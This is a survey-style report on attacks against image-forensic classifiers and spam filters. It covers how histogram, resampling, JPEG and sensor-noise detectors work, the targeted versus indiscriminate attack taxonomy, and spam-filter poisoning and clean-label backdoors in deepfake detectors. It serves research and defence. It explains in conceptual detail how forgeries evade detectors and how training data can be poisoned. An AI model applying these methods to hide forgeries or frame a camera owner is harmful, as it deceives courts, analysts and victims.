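# Targeted and indiscriminate attacks on machine-learning classifiers, and their use against image forensics

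## What forensic classifiers look for and how they are attacked

Image forensics is the study of where a digital image came from and what happened to it afterwards, using evidence in the image itself. Much of this work is done by programs called forensic classifiers, or detectors, which assign an image to a class such as original, edited or machine-generated. Counter-forensics is the practice of altering an image, or how it is made, so that a detector assigns it to the wrong class. These attacks are called targeted or indiscriminate depending on how specific they are.

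In *Counter-Forensics*, Böhme and Kirchner (2012) treat every forensic judgement as a classification by someone who had no part in making the image and knows only what the file reveals about how it was made. The classes depend on the question. Manipulation detection needs two, original and processed. Camera identification needs one for each model or device, and telling photographs from computer-generated pictures needs two. An image can be processed without being faked, as when a newspaper shrinks and recompresses a photograph without changing what it shows. In Böhme and Kirchner's example, a judge in a traffic case may well accept compressed images that a driver emailed to an insurer, but the same compression traces become suspicious if the driver claims that the images are the raw camera files.

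### The traces

Changing an image's contrast disturbs its grey-level histogram, the count of pixels at each brightness from 0 to 255. Editing software maps each level x through a curve, such as 255 × (x/255)^1.2, and rounds to a whole number. With this curve, levels 9 and 10 both become 5, while only level 8 becomes 4 and only level 11 becomes 6, so level 5 gets roughly twice as many pixels as its neighbours. Near white the curve is steeper, so 253 stays at 253, 252 becomes 251, and no level becomes 252. The edited histogram has peaks and gaps where a photograph's is usually smooth. In *Forensic Detection of Image Manipulation Using Statistical Intrinsic Fingerprints*, Stamm and Liu reported that their detectors, each built for one processing operation, detected that operation with a probability of 99% at a false-alarm probability of 7% or less, aside from exceptional cases.

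Resizing and rotating leave a different mark, because the software computes pixels that the camera never recorded. Stretching a row with the values 10, 20 and 40 by simple averaging produces 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, in which every second value is the mean of its neighbours. Popescu and Farid (2005), in *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting traces of re-sampling*, showed how to detect such correlations automatically in any portion of an image. Their method, as *On the Role of Differentiation for Resampling Detection* (2012) describes it, uses an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating which pixels depend on their neighbours and re-estimating the rule that connects them. The output is a map of probabilities, which repeats at regular intervals if the image has been resized. The repetition helps the analyst because it adds up over the whole picture, while the scene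 does not. Popescu and Farid demonstrated the technique on files with little or no compression, which is a significant restriction because most pictures in circulation are JPEGs.

JPEG compression leaves its own traces. It cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, converts each block into 64 coefficients that describe how strongly brightness varies at different spatial frequencies, divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result. If the step for one frequency is 5, the coefficients at that frequency are always close to multiples of 5 after decompression. If someone then edits the picture and saves it again with a step of 3, the values 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 become 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10, and the histogram bins for 1, 4, 6 and 9 stay almost empty. A single compression doesn't leave such gaps, so they are evidence that the file was edited or at least saved a second time.

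Camera identification relies on imperfections in the imaging sensor, which Fridrich, in *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic*, compares to fingerprints or skin blemishes. An analyst smooths an image and subtracts the result from the original, which leaves the noise. Averaging this noise over many pictures from one camera gives a reference pattern. A high correlation between that pattern and the noise in a new image suggests that the same camera took it. In an experiment that Böhme and Kirchner recount, images from a Canon S70 correlated clearly with that camera's reference pattern, and images from three other devices did not.

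Many generated images come from a decoder rather than a camera sensor, and the decoder can leave a detectable trace. A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, composes an image in compressed form, then turns it into pixels with the decoder half of an autoencoder (a network that compresses and restores images). *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) tests for this by passing an image through the same autoencoder again, which barely changes a generated image but changes a photograph more. With the exact decoder of each of four Stable Diffusion versions, the test caught 94 to 100% of that version's images while wrongly flagging 5% of photographs. With near-identical decoders, it caught only 7 to 42%. The trace is also fragile. One resize followed by a JPEG save, or a mild blur, lowered the performance of the trained forms of Pandey's detector by 19 to 27 points, compared with at most 8 for a detector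 that relies on the content of the picture.

### From features to a verdict

The simplest detector computes one number from the image and compares it with a threshold. Most cameras measure only one of three colours at each pixel and fill in the other two from neighbouring pixels, which leaves a regular pattern that later editing tends to destroy. Böhme and Kirchner report a test in which a score for the strength of this pattern, with a threshold of 0.4, separated 1,000 original images from 1,000 manipulated ones without error.

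One number is usually not enough, so for years the standard approach was to combine a set of hand-made features with a support vector machine. For example, an invented detector of contrast changes could use two features: g, the number of empty grey levels, and p, the height of the tallest histogram peak relative to its neighbours. The score is 0.2g + p − 4, and anything above 0 counts as edited. An untouched photograph with g = 1 and p = 1.3 scores −2.5, while an edited one with g = 20 and p = 2.1 scores 2.1. The analyst chooses the features, and the support vector machine learns the weights from labelled examples by finding the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. Real detectors differ mainly in having more features and often a curved boundary. *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* (Nowroozi, Dehghantanha and colleagues, 2020) lists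 detectors of double JPEG compression that use the mean, variance and entropy of an image's statistics, or the first significant digits of its coefficients.

A convolutional neural network learns the features too. It passes many small filters over the image, feeds their outputs to further layers of filters and reduces the result to a score. Training adjusts all the filters together until the scores fit the labels. Some designers of forensic networks put a fixed filter in front to suppress the scene and keep the fine noise. According to Nowroozi and colleagues, learning all the filters from data also works if there is enough of it.

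Recent designs still mix the two approaches. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, built a detector of generated images that uses both fixed filters and learned layers. The filters first bring out texture, colour differences and resampling residue, and the learned layers then combine these with statistics of the image's frequencies. The detector gives each image a score between 0 and 1 and labels it as generated if the score is above 0.5.

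The cues a learned detector uses are much harder to state than "empty grey levels". *ForensicConcept* (2026) mapped the image regions that drive a forensic detector and found them scattered over backgrounds, textures and smooth areas, unlike the regions that matter to a classifier of picture content. It also suggests that detectors may learn shortcuts specific to the generators in their training data. Results from Ding and colleagues are consistent with this. They tested 15 published detectors, with their released weights, on a set that was half real photographs and half images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026. Most of the detectors had an accuracy of about 50%, the level of chance, and three detected at most 0.2% of the generated images. After training on a small part of the new collection, the best detector, which was their own, reached 88.5% on generators it had trained on, but only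 69.8% and 68.3% on two other collections.

### Errors and how to count them

A detector of edited images can make two kinds of error. In a missed detection, it passes an edited image as original, and in a false alarm, it flags an original as edited. If a detector flags 45 of 50 edited images and 5 of 50 originals, it has missed 5 edited images and raised 5 false alarms, so both error rates are 10%.

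Those rates can mislead outside the laboratory, where edited images may be rare. Among 10,000 images of which 100 are edited, the same detector would flag 90 edited images and 990 originals, so only one flagged image in twelve would be edited. Böhme and Kirchner suggest that practical use might require false-alarm rates below 1%. Moving the threshold to lower one error rate raises the other, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Pandey sets the threshold using only real photographs, so that the detector flags 5% of them, and then counts how many generated images it catches.

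To evaluate a detector without depending on a single threshold, researchers plot its detection rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen edited image scores higher than a randomly chosen original, with ties counting half. If two edited images score 0.9 and 0.6 and two originals score 0.7 and 0.2, the edited image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

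In the figures that Nowroozi and colleagues collect, the performance of one detector of double JPEG compression depends heavily on the quality settings of the two saves. The AUC was 1.00 when the first save was at quality 70 and the second at 80. It was 0.70 for 90 and then 70, because the coarser second save removes much of the first one's trace. It fell to 0.49 when both saves were at 70, because quantizing with the same step a second time barely changes the coefficients.

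A detector with a high AUC can rank images almost perfectly and still miss all the edited ones if its threshold is set too high. Ding and colleagues considered whether poorly set thresholds explained why some detectors failed on new generators. They rejected this explanation because average precision, which like AUC does not depend on a single threshold, was no higher than 59.2% for any of those detectors.

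### What counts as an attack

Böhme and Kirchner define a detector as vulnerable if three conditions hold. There must be a way to process an image I into an image J that the detector classifies differently. Both images must represent the same scene equally well, within a stated tolerance. And the attacker must have a realistic chance of finding the change with limited computing power.

A counter-forensic attack hides the traces of a forgery and should not change the picture in any way a viewer would notice. The forgery itself is a separate, earlier step. For example, a forger first removes a person from a photograph, which changes its meaning and leaves traces, and then uses a counter-forensic attack to hide those traces.

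The invented contrast detector shows why such attacks can succeed. It reduces millions of pixels to two numbers, so the attacker has to change only those two. A little noise in the right grey levels might fill most of the gaps, so that g drops from 20 to 3 and p from 2.1 to 1.5. The score then falls from 2.1 to −1.9, and the edited image passes as original although it still looks the same. Böhme and Kirchner say more generally that the more restricted the analyst's model of an image is, the easier it is to get around. A second detector with other features might still catch the forgery.

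The obvious motive for attacking image forensics is to profit from a manipulated picture, and Böhme and Kirchner describe others. Researchers attack detectors to learn how reliable they are, much as cryptanalysts attack ciphers. Sensor noise can also link a picture to the camera that took it, and so to the photographer, so removing such traces is useful to whistle-blowers and other sources who need anonymity. Some authors have proposed building counter-forensics into cameras to stop competitors from reconstructing the cameras' internal processing. Böhme and Kirchner doubt that manufacturers who compete on image quality would accept the loss of quality.

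Research on attacks against machine learning also classifies them by *influence*, meaning what the attacker can alter, and *violation*, meaning the kind of error the attack causes. A causative attack corrupts the detector by adding misleading examples to its training data. An exploratory attack alters only the images given to the detector after training. An integrity violation makes manipulated images pass as clean. In the test with 50 edited images, it might raise the number of missed detections from 5 to 40 while false alarms stay at 5. An availability violation increases both kinds of error, with so many false alarms that the detector becomes unusable. In *Adversarial Multimedia Forensics*, Barni, Stamm and Tondi observe that the large majority of counter-forensic methods act at test time and usually aim to cause missed detections.

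*Knowledge* is what the attacker knows about the detector. Barni and colleagues describe a detector by its algorithm and parameters, its features and, if it learns from examples, its training data. An attacker with perfect knowledge has all of these and can search directly for the smallest change that produces the wrong answer. An attacker with limited knowledge lacks some of them, most often the training images, which outsiders rarely see. Böhme and Kirchner give a reason to take the assumption of perfect knowledge seriously. Evidence used to convict someone in a public court has to withstand scrutiny by independent experts, who would learn how the detector works.

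### Measuring the change

An attack that ruins the picture is of little use, so experiments report distortion, the distance between the image before the attack and the image after it. Mean squared error (MSE) takes the difference at each of the n pixels, squares it and averages:

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (Iₖ − Jₖ)²

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, relative to the largest possible pixel value, which is 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image:

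PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Higher PSNR means less distortion. If every pixel changes by one grey level, the MSE is 1 and the PSNR is about 48 dB. A change of five levels everywhere gives an MSE of 25 and a PSNR of about 34 dB. For an attack that hides a contrast change, Böhme and Kirchner cite about 47.5 dB, close to one level per pixel. This is measured against an image with the same contrast change made in the ordinary way, so it includes the distortion from hiding the edit but not from the edit itself.

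Neither measure shows how noticeable a change is. Changing a single pixel by 100 levels in an image of 10,000 pixels gives the same MSE as changing every pixel by one, but the results look nothing alike. Of the attacks Böhme and Kirchner surveyed, replacing one camera's noise pattern with another's scored worst, averaging below 30 dB, though much of the measured change came from a correction step that photographers use to improve their pictures.

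## What "targeted" and "indiscriminate" mean

Nowroozi and colleagues call an attack on a classifier targeted if the attacker wants to deceive "a specific algorithm or specific group of samples". They call it indiscriminate if the attacker has a more flexible goal or attacks a whole class of algorithms. A sample here is a single image that the detector has to classify. Some attacks satisfy both definitions, such as one that uses a specific group of images to deceive a whole class of algorithms.

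Suppose an attacker computes one faint noise pattern that makes a particular network misjudge almost any photograph. The attack is targeted because it deceives one specific algorithm, but it is also indiscriminate because the attacker has a flexible goal and doesn't mind which photographs the network gets wrong. Both terms also apply when a forger repairs the histogram of a single photograph so thoroughly that no histogram detector would flag it. That attack is targeted because the forger cares about one sample, and indiscriminate because it is aimed at a class of algorithms.

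The definition fails on such cases because it uses one word to answer two separate questions: which images the attacker wants the detector to get wrong, and which detectors the attack works against. A doctoral thesis from the same year, *Machine Learning Techniques for Image Forensics in Adversarial Setting* (Nowroozi, 2020), mixes the two slightly differently. It defines a targeted attack by the algorithm alone, without mentioning a group of samples, but defines an indiscriminate attack by both the flexible goal and the class of algorithms. The two questions come from different fields, and each field had its own clear definition.

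### Which images the attacker cares about

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) discusses attacks on intrusion detection systems, which classify network events as normal or hostile. It defines an attack's specificity by the points the attacker is interested in, where a point is an individual event that the system classifies. A targeted attacker concentrates on one point or a few, for example to get one particular exploit past the system. An indiscriminate attacker has a "more flexible goal" that covers a very general class of points, such as "any false negative", and would settle for getting any exploit through. The paper describes specificity as a continuous spectrum. In image forensics, an attacker interested in all photographs of one politician, or in everything that one image generator produces, would fall somewhere in the middle. The definition does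 not depend on the number of detectors.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) later expressed the same idea with a cost function, which assigns a number to each combination of an instance, its true label and the label the classifier gives it. In a targeted attack, the high costs to the defender fall on a few instances, while in an indiscriminate attack they are spread over many. For example, a driver who sends an insurer one doctored photograph gains only from an error on that photograph, whereas someone who fills a website with generated portraits gains a little from each one that passes as real.

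Indiscriminate attackers in this sense can have different goals. In one example from 2010, a spammer has many variants of a message and needs only one of them to get through. In another, an attacker wants a filter to block a large part of someone's legitimate mail. The difference affects how hard the attacker's task is. Suppose a detector misses 2% of edited images and its errors are independent. Without any counter-forensics, a forger who has 200 fakes and needs any one of them to pass succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. A forger who needs one particular fake to pass has a 2% chance. A forger who wants most of the 200 to pass has to attack the detector.

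Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, keep the definition by samples and illustrate it with two attacks on SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores words by how often they occur in spam and in legitimate mail. Both attacks corrupt the filter's training data. In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages containing a huge vocabulary, so that the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam and blocks legitimate mail in general. In the focused attack, the attacker sends messages with words likely to occur in one expected email, so that the filter blocks that email. They call the dictionary attack indiscriminate and the focused attack targeted. If attacks were classified by the number of detectors, both would be targeted, because both attack the same program.

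### Which detectors the attack works against

Böhme and Kirchner classify attacks by detector, regardless of how many pictures the forger has. They borrow the distinction from digital watermarking and from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in ordinary files, and use "universal" as the opposite of "targeted". A targeted attack exploits the weaknesses of one forensic algorithm, and an algorithm with a different or better model of images may well detect the result. In a universal attack, the forger tries to preserve or restore as many statistical properties of the image as possible, so that the forgery also gets past tools the forger has never seen.

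The invented contrast detector from the previous section shows how targeted and indiscriminate attacks differ. The attack described there gets the edited image past that detector but leaves three empty grey levels in the histogram. A second histogram detector might flag every image with more than two empty levels, and it would still catch this one. Suppose the forger instead gives the image the complete histogram of the untouched photograph from the same example, which has only one empty level. Both detectors then let the image through. Any other detector that looks only at the histogram must classify the forged image the same way as the untouched photograph, because its input is identical. A detector that compares neighbouring pixels could still tell them apart.

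Barni and colleagues define universal attacks relative to a fixed set of features. They write a detector as φ(L, X), where X is the set of features it uses and L is the algorithm with all its parameters. A universal attack works against φ(L′, X) for every L′. The attacker must know the features but not what the analyst computes from them. Böhme and Kirchner's universal attack is broader, since it isn't tied to a fixed X.

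Böhme and Kirchner also give a measure of how close an attack comes to that ambition. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the images the forger wants to imitate and P₁ the distribution of the attacked images. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

D(P₀, P₁) = Σ P₀(I) · log [P₀(I) / P₁(I)]

The sum runs over all possible images I. If D is at most ε, the attack is *ε-reliable* against every forensic algorithm for that decision. If D is 0, attacked and authentic images have the same distribution, and no analysis of the image can tell them apart. For a targeted attack, the same comparison is limited to the image properties that one detector's model takes into account.

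An attack can be perfect against one detector and poor against another. Suppose a detector checks only whether an image has more than five empty grey levels, which is true of 10% of originals and 10% of attacked images. The divergence for this feature is 0. A second detector checks for a pattern among neighbouring pixels that occurs in 10% of originals but 50% of attacked images. The divergence is now 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.53 bits, so the second detector can partly distinguish attacked images from originals.

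Nobody can calculate D for real photographs, because nobody knows their full distribution. In 2012, Böhme and Kirchner considered it an open question whether image models would ever be good enough for an attack to survive combinations of forensic algorithms. They warned that applying all known targeted attacks together doesn't generally produce a universal one, because the attacks interfere with each other. For example, filling the gaps in a histogram might disturb the relations between pixels that another attack has repaired.

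### Which wrong answer the attacker wants

A third use of "targeted" concerns the label. Someone who wants to protect a source may only need an analyst to attribute a photograph to any camera other than the one that took it. Someone who wants to frame a particular person needs the analyst to name that person's camera. In *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli call the first aim error-generic and the second error-specific. They distinguish this from attack specificity, which they, like Barreno and colleagues, define by the samples an attack is aimed at.

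They give a formula for each. Let fⱼ(x) be the classifier's score for class j on image x, let k be the true class and let t be the class the attacker wants. Within a limit on distortion, the attacker tries to make one of these quantities as large as possible:

Error-generic: max over j ≠ k of fⱼ(x) − fₖ(x)

Error-specific: fₜ(x) − max over j ≠ t of fⱼ(x)

Each attack succeeds when its quantity is above 0. Suppose a photograph comes from camera A, and the classifier's scores are 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. A small change to the image shifts the scores to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The error-generic quantity is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so an attacker who only wanted to hide camera A has succeeded. An attacker who wanted the classifier to answer C has failed, because the error-specific quantity is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4.

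With only two classes, the formulas become the same. If the true class is "edited", the only wrong answer is "original", so both quantities equal the score for "original" minus the score for "edited". The only remaining difference is whether the error is a missed detection or a false alarm, which depends on the image's true class. The distinction between integrity and availability violations already covers this.

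This probably explains why the early taxonomies had no category for the label. Barreno and colleagues limited their 2010 analysis to two classes and left the extension to later work, although SpamBayes sorts email into spam, legitimate and unsure. *Wild Patterns* introduces the two kinds of error when it moves from two-class to multiclass classifiers. The label also matters for a detector that sorts images into original, edited and machine-generated, because someone passing off a generated image as a photograph gains little if the detector calls it edited.

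The number of answers a detector can give depends on the analyst's question. If the analyst asks which of 50 cameras took a photograph, there are 50 possible answers, and an attacker can choose which wrong one to aim for. If the question is whether one particular camera took it, the answer is yes or no, so there is only one wrong answer to aim for, even though the attacker may alter the image in exactly the same way.

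Papers use "targeted" and "indiscriminate" in more than one sense. Biggio and Roli note that a 2016 paper by Papernot and colleagues used the words for specific and generic errors. Biggio and Roli don't adopt this usage because readers could confuse it with the older meaning. Yet they reproduce a diagram from earlier work that has the headings "Targeted evasion" and "Indiscriminate evasion" over examples of error-specific and error-generic attacks. Readers therefore have to check what "targeted attack" means in each paper, even one that warns about the problem. This report uses "label-targeted" for attacks meant to produce one particular wrong answer.

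### One change for many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern v that an attacker can add to many different images, causing the detector to misjudge the altered image I + v in a large share of cases. In an ordinary attack, the attacker computes a new v for each image I.

A universal perturbation is a method of attack, while "indiscriminate by sample" describes the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants errors on every image can compute a separate change for each one, which is indiscriminate by sample but involves no universal perturbation. An attacker might also prepare one pattern and use it only on photographs of a single person. Nor does a universal perturbation necessarily work against many detectors. If the attacker computed it for one network, it may work only against that network.

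### Five attacks classified

The table applies the four questions to five attacks. The first four rows are for a detector that labels an image "original" or "edited", and the last is for one that attributes an image to one of many cameras. A gradient attack uses the direction in which small pixel changes alter a network's score fastest.

| Attack | Which detectors? | Which images? | Which wrong answer? | One change for many images? |
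|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack on one photo and one network | One network: targeted | One photo: targeted | No choice | No |
| One noise pattern for all photos against one network | One network: targeted | Any photo: indiscriminate | No choice | Yes |
| Histogram correction of one photo against all histogram detectors | A class: indiscriminate | One photo: targeted | No choice | No |
| Recompression of every upload | No particular detector: indiscriminate | Any upload: indiscriminate | No choice | No, the operation is the same but the pixel changes differ |
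| Photo made to look as if it came from a named person's camera | Camera identification from sensor noise: targeted | One photo: targeted | The named camera: label-targeted | No |

The first four attacks cover all four combinations of answers about detectors and images, so neither answer determines the other. The joint definition in the survey by Nowroozi and colleagues would make the noise pattern and the histogram correction targeted and indiscriminate at the same time.

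Recompression isn't always an attack. A website that recompresses uploads to save space removes the same traces as someone who does it to hide forgeries. Barreno and colleagues' question is about the attacker's intention, so it applies only when there is an attacker. The question about detectors applies in both cases because it doesn't depend on intention.

The faked camera is also a less clear-cut case than the table makes it look. Several programs may identify cameras by their sensor noise, and a convincing copy of the noise could fool more than one of them. The question about detectors, like the one about images, has answers ranging from one trained network, to every detector that uses certain features, to every detector there is. Böhme and Kirchner treat attacks on camera identification as targeted because they exploit weaknesses of that method. They add that inserting the new camera's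 pattern isn't enough, since a distorted version of the old pattern remains in the image. A careful analyst might therefore notice that the photograph matches two cameras suspiciously well.

### Whether "universal" and "indiscriminate" are synonyms

"Indiscriminate" and "universal" are close to synonyms only when both words refer to detectors. Barni and colleagues use "universal" for an attack that works against every detector using certain features. Nowroozi and colleagues call such an attack both "indiscriminate" and "universal".

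"Indiscriminate" and "universal" are not equivalent once the choice of images is considered. A spammer who disguises any spam to get past one filter is indiscriminate in Barreno and colleagues' sense, but the attack is not universal. Correcting one photograph's histogram is universal in Barni and colleagues' sense, yet the forger may care only about that photograph. A universal perturbation can be specific to a single network, which makes it targeted with respect to the algorithm.

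Even among forensic researchers who classify attacks by counting detectors, "universal" has a wider and a narrower meaning. Böhme and Kirchner include lossy but legitimate processing, such as strong recompression, which destroys the traces and some of the picture's quality without restoring anything. Barni and colleagues put such processing in a separate category, laundering, and keep "universal" for attacks on detectors with known features. Recompression might get a forged photograph accepted as an ordinary image from the web, but the forger can no longer plausibly claim that it is an untouched camera file. A forger who restores the histogram can still make that claim, at least if the image is checked only with histogram detectors.

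### Whether a targeted attack requires perfect knowledge

Several definitions link an attack's specificity to the attacker's knowledge, but evidence in the same works indicates that a targeted attack does not require complete knowledge of the detector. Böhme and Kirchner say that a targeted attacker "usually knows" the algorithm. Barni and colleagues introduce targeted attacks under the heading of perfect knowledge, and Nowroozi's thesis says that the attacker's knowledge determines the specificity of the attack, "although indirectly".

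Huang and colleagues tested the focused attack, which is targeted by sample, on SpamBayes with an attacker who knew only part of the email to be blocked. In their simulation, the attacker had a 50% chance of guessing each word of the target email correctly. They averaged the results over 200 target emails and found the attack highly effective even when attack messages made up a small percentage of the training data. The attack would have been optimal if the attacker had known the whole email.

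Huang and colleagues' second case is an anomaly detector that monitors the volume of traffic in a large network. The attacker picks one traffic flow and adds traffic to it while the detector is learning, so that the detector later fails to flag a flood of traffic along that flow. They compare uninformed, locally informed and globally informed versions of the attack, which have the same target and differ only in how much the attacker knows.

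Both examples concern targeting by sample. For targeting by algorithm, the best counterexample comes from Barni and colleagues. An attacker who doesn't know everything about a detector can build a stand-in for it, called a surrogate, carry out a targeted attack on the surrogate, and hope that the result transfers to the real detector. This attack is still targeted by definition, because the attacker has one specific detector in mind, even if they have to guess some of its properties. How often the attack transfers is an empirical question.

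Perfect knowledge doesn't imply a targeted attack either. An attacker who knows everything about a network can use that knowledge to compute one noise pattern for all photographs, which is indiscriminate by sample. An attacker who knows a histogram detector completely can still restore the whole histogram, in case the analyst changes the detector.

Biggio and Roli avoid these confusions by treating knowledge as a separate dimension. They also distinguish several degrees of limited knowledge. An attacker with surrogate data knows the features and the kind of algorithm but has to collect similar training images. An attacker with surrogate learners doesn't know the kind of algorithm either. They say that even in a "zero-knowledge" attack, the attacker knows what task the classifier performs and has some idea of which changes could affect its features. Otherwise the attacker might change things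 that the classifier doesn't use.

The current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also separates the attacker's knowledge from the attacker's goals. A summary in an OECD policy catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), lists the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge as separate items, alongside learning methods and the stages at which attacks occur.

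The claim is still partly true, because knowledge of the detector affects how well a targeted attack is likely to work and how much distortion it needs. To exploit a particular weakness, an attacker needs at least a good guess at what it is. An attacker with complete knowledge can also search for the smallest change that works, as the previous section explained. But a poorly informed attacker can still have a very specific target.

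### The three types of limited-knowledge attack

Barni and colleagues' 2018 overview divides attacks with limited knowledge into surrogate, universal and laundering attacks. Each type implies something about which detectors the attack is for, as well as what the attacker knows, but none specifies which images the attacker cares about.

In a surrogate attack, the attacker knows part of the detector φ(L, X) and fills in the rest. If two parameters l₁ and l₂ are unknown, the attacker guesses them and attacks the resulting detector. An attacker who lacks the training data uses similar images instead. The attack is targeted by algorithm because it imitates one particular detector. Barni and colleagues count copying a camera's noise pattern as a surrogate attack, because the forger has to estimate the pattern from available pictures. The faked-camera attack in the table is therefore a limited-knowledge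 attack targeted by algorithm, sample and label.

In a universal attack, the attacker knows which features the analyst uses but not what the analyst does with them. The attack is indiscriminate by algorithm, but only among detectors that use those features. Barni and colleagues give examples of attacks on detectors that use histograms of pixel values or of JPEG coefficients.

A laundering attacker has only a general idea of how the detector works and applies ordinary processing, such as adding noise, filtering, resizing or recompressing. Barni and colleagues say that such an attack does not aim at any specific detector or class of detectors, which puts it at the indiscriminate end of the scale. They note in a footnote that other researchers often call these attacks targeted.

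Attacks that hide resizing show how this disagreement arises. One adds noise to an image's fine detail during resizing, to break up the regular pattern that detectors look for. Böhme and Kirchner include it in their survey of targeted attacks because it was designed to exploit a weakness in a known kind of detector. Nowroozi and colleagues list it under laundering because the attacker uses no optimisation and needs the detector only afterwards, to check that the attack worked.

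## Attacks on chosen images and attacks on any image

An attacker targeting one image needs different knowledge from an attacker who will accept errors on any image, and usually has to change less. The clearest measurements of this come from research on email.

### Two ways to spoil a spam filter

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested the dictionary attack and the focused attack on SpamBayes. They assumed that the attacker can get messages into the filter's training data and that the filter's owner labels them all as spam. These labels are correct because the messages are spam, but the words from legitimate email inside them damage the filter.

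SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam):

P(w) = H·s / (H·s + S·h)

Here S and H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and s and h are how many of each contain the word. Suppose there are 5,000 messages of each kind, and a common word occurs in 200 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages. Its score is 0.048. If the attacker sends 100 messages containing that word, the score rises to 0.35. The same attack raises the score of a rare word that occurs in two legitimate messages and no spam from 0 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues point out that rare words are the easiest to corrupt but seldom appear in the mail that the attacker wants to block.

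SpamBayes smooths these scores and combines the most informative ones into a score for the whole message. By default, it classifies messages scoring up to 0.15 as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam and the rest as unsure.

Nelson and colleagues carried out the dictionary attack with messages containing the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups. When these messages made up 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. An ordinary English dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and misspellings that people use in email. Barreno and colleagues later reported results for inboxes of about 1,000 messages, where attack messages again made up 1%. Without an attack, the filter recognised 97% of legitimate mail. The share fell to 66% with the English dictionary, 47% with the Usenet words and 4.6% with an idealised attack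 that included every possible word.

The 1% figure understates the attack's size because the attack messages are extremely long. When the Usenet attack made up 2% of the messages, it contained about 6.4 times as many words as the original training set.

A company might use the focused attack to block a rival's bid for a contract. Barreno and colleagues simulated it on 35 target messages, with 1% contamination, and varied the share of each target's words that the attacker guessed correctly:

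| Words guessed | Target accepted as legitimate | Target marked unsure | Target marked spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

The attack depends on knowledge of the target because it raises the scores of only the words the attacker includes. The scores of all other words fall slightly, since more spam now lacks them. In the example above, the common word's score would drop from 0.048 to 0.047 if the attacker left it out. A message made up mostly of words the attacker failed to guess therefore still looks legitimate.

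Nelson and colleagues show that both attacks solve the same problem, which is to choose the words that most increase the expected spam score of the next legitimate message. An attacker who knows nothing about that message should include every possible word, while one who knows its exact text needs only the words in it. Adding the rest of the dictionary wouldn't weaken the attack on that message, but it would ruin the filter for all other mail. The victim might then switch the filter off and receive the rival's bid after all. So knowing the target makes the attack smaller and harder to notice.

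### Poisoned forensic detectors

Attackers can also poison the training data of an image detector. The invented contrast detector flags an image if its score, 0.2g + p − 4, is above 0. Suppose an attacker adds many untouched photographs labelled "edited" to its training data, and the detector learns 0.2g + p − 1 instead. The untouched photograph that used to score −2.5 now scores 0.5, so the detector flags it and many others like it. This attack is the forensic equivalent of the dictionary attack, and the owner would notice it as soon as they tested the detector on ordinary photographs.

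A backdoor is much harder to notice. The attacker puts a mark, called a trigger, on some of the training images so that the detector learns to associate the mark with one class. The contrast detector might learn the score 0.2g + p − 5m − 4, where m is 1 if the image has the mark and 0 if it doesn't. Unmarked images get the same scores as before, so a test on clean images doesn't reveal the backdoor. But the edited image that used to score 2.1 scores −2.9 once the attacker adds the mark, and it passes as original.

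A backdoor falls between the two spam attacks in how narrowly it targets samples. It causes errors only on images the attacker has marked, but unlike the sender of a focused attack, the attacker doesn't have to choose those images in advance.

In several studies, researchers have planted backdoors in detectors of deepfakes, which are fake images or videos of people, often with one face swapped for another. In *Where the Devil Hides* (2025), a generator network turns a 100-bit passcode into the trigger pattern. The poisoned training data also includes images with patterns from other, random passcodes. In one version of the attack, these images keep their true labels, which teaches the detector to react to the attacker's passcode rather than to such patterns in general. The study covers four general-purpose image networks trained on deepfakes and four specialised detectors.

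A backdoor can have little effect on a detector's ordinary performance, as results from a related task show. Face-spoofing detectors check whether an image shows a live person or something like a printed photograph. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025), images with the trigger passed as "Live", while the detectors' overall accuracy did not drop significantly. Some detection methods resisted the attack better than others.

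The owner might still find the poison by inspecting the training data. This is easier if the attacker also gives the marked images false labels, which *Checkerboard* (2026) calls a dirty-label attack, because a careful auditor could spot a fake face labelled "real". In a clean-label attack, the attacker marks only images that already belong to the desired class, such as real faces labelled "real", so every label is correct. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoned Forgery Face*, built a clean-label backdoor for face-forgery detectors. It beat earlier backdoors by 16.39% on an AUC-based measure of attack success, and its largest pixel change was 12.65% smaller.

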